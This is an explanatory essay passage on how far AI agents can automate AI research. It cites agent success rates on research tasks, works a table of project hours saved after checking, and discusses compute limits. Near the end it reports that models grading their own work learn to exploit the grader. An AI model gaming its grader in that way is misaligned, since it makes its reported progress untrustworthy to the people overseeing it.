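The number of people willing to work on AGI will matter less if the leading AI companies succeed in automating AI research. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 AI researchers, reports that this is increasingly a top priority at those companies.

OpenAI's November report estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

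These rates don't translate directly into faster research. Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, and an agent could try half of that work. Checking the agent's work takes 10 hours, a fifth as long as doing it, and the researcher has to redo whatever the agent got wrong.

| Agent's success rate | Hours of work saved | Hours saved after checking | Length of project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 11.5 | 1.5 | 98.5 hours |
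| 46% | 23 | 13 | 87 hours |
| 79% | 39.5 | 29.5 | 70.5 hours |
| 100% | 50 | 40 | 60 hours |

In this example, doubling the success rate from 23% to 46% makes the agent almost nine times as useful, because the time spent checking stays the same. But even an agent that never fails shortens the project by only 40%, since the researcher still does the other half and checks everything.

The example leaves out that a researcher can run many agents at once and try ideas that nobody would otherwise have had time for. But OpenAI's figures cover only the tasks that people chose to hand over, which are probably those that suit agents best, and more agents can't speed up a training experiment if the chips are already busy. So the number of human researchers still limits progress in 2026, but less than it did, and computing power limits it more. Refusing to work at a lab probably has more effect now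 than it will when agents can do most of the job.

Agents could in principle help people outside the labs too. A small team with an unfashionable design might use them to write software in a month that once took a university group several years. However, the review *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds that AI systems improve themselves well on code and mathematics, where they can check the answers, and poorly elsewhere. When models grade their own work, they learn to exploit the grader. An agent working on Hyperon would have no measure of progress comparable to a language model's loss.
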